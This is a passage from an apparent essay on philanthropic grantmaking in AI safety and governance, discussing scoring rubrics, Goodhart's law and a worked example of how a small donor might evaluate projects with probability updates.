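One grantmaker replied that applicants would game the measures. If funders counted meetings with Congress, for example, advocates might arrange hundreds of useless ones. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to score well on it. The head of the Center answered that funders could score the quality of the meetings too. He pointed out that restaurants know what is on a food inspector's checklist, and the checklist still makes them clean their kitchens.

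The comparison works better for housing than for research. An inspector can see a dirty floor and a judge can count apartments, but deciding whether a meeting with a senator's aide was useful takes the same kind of judgement the rubric was supposed to limit. In a later exchange, he suggested counting edits to bills and endorsements in congressional press releases. These would be harder to fake, though several groups might claim credit for the same edit.

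At least one fund has used formal criteria. European AI Fund's *What we learned from our renewals process* describes scoring proposals from existing grantees in two phases. The second considered the mix of expertise and countries, and favoured organisations that the fund's partner foundations were unlikely to support directly. The fund found these criteria very helpful, although the decisions were still hard and it had problems with budgets. This example counts against the view of a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, who doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria. He said that his own fund deliberately included people with different principles.

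The point about different principles is more serious, because a single rubric could make every manager reject the same unusual project. The essay answered that each grantmaker could publish their own criteria. That would preserve their differences and help applicants decide whom to approach, so it seems better than having no written criteria.

Another of the fund's managers once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses. A rubric can be useful without such estimates. Grantmakers could give points for finished work, a realistic budget and references from people who do not depend on the applicant, and judge the value of the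 idea separately.

The essay estimated that Open Philanthropy could spend about $600,000 a year on designing and explaining rubrics for AI governance grants, roughly half a per cent of what it gave in that area. Applicants would have to spend time on the rubrics too. In Bak-Coleman's example, 300 people each spend a day applying for a one-year fellowship, and the applications use up more research time than the fellowship pays for. A funder that makes small grants should therefore keep its rubric short.

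### A routine for $50,000 and 20 hours

Suppose a donor has $50,000 to give, 20 hours to spend and one trusted friend who works in AI safety. Hiring an analyst to write criteria and run a grant round might cost $50,000, according to the essay on rubrics, so the donor has to do the work himself. He could divide his time like this:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Choose a fund as a fallback and write down what a good grant would achieve | 1 |
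| Get the friend's suggestions and forecasts in writing | 1 |
| Find out who has already funded or rejected each project | 2 |
| Read the best work from three projects and score it | 6 |
| Check the documents of the two best | 2 |
| Speak to their former colleagues | 3 |
| Ask both applicants the same questions | 2 |
| Make the decision and agree the stages | 1 |
| Review progress before the second payment and after a year | 2 |

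The donor first chooses a fallback for his money so that he doesn't feel obliged to fund one of his friend's suggestions. He then asks her to suggest six projects, including at least two run by people she doesn't know socially, and to say how she knows the people running the others. For each project, she also estimates the chance that it will produce a particular result within a year.

He then looks up the six projects in Manifund's *Trace*, a public database of AI safety grants, and emails the likely funders to ask whether they turned down any of the projects. If two already have enough money and a fund rejected a third for reasons he finds convincing, he has three left to consider.

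A donor reads the applicants' work before he speaks to any of them, so that a pleasant conversation does not colour his opinion of it. He drops one project that looks weak. His friend lives with the leader of project A but knows project B only through its published work.

As in the earlier examples, each project starts with a 10% chance of being good. The friend's vouch multiplies the odds by 2 for project A, which her housemate leads, and by 6 for project B. The donor expects to like 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, so a favourable reading multiplies the odds by 3. He then calls a former colleague of each applicant, choosing someone the applicant did not name. He expects such colleagues to praise 80% of good applicants and 30% of bad ones. He hears praise for A's leader and criticism of B's.

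| Chance that the project is good | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After the friend's vouch | 18% | 40% |
| After the donor reads and likes the work | 40% | 67% |
| After the call to a former colleague | 64% | 36% |

Project B was well ahead until the last call. The donor should tell its leader about the criticism, if he can do so without exposing the colleague, and listen to the reply. If the reply doesn't change his assessment, he chooses Project A.

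A newcomer may be wrong to trust his own reading. If it had no value as evidence, A would end at 37% and B at 16%. A would still be just above the one-in-three bar, so he has a good reason to pay in stages. He gives A $15,000 for the first four months and promises the other $35,000 if the team produces what they agreed on or has a good explanation. Because his friend lives with the person who would get the money, he asks someone else to help him decide. If the project fails the review, the $35,000 goes to his fallback fund.

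A year later, the donor checks his friend's forecasts for all six projects, including those he did not fund. Checking only the one he funded would give him a single result to judge her by. At six a year, he will have a dozen after two years, enough to start noticing whether she is too generous to her friends.
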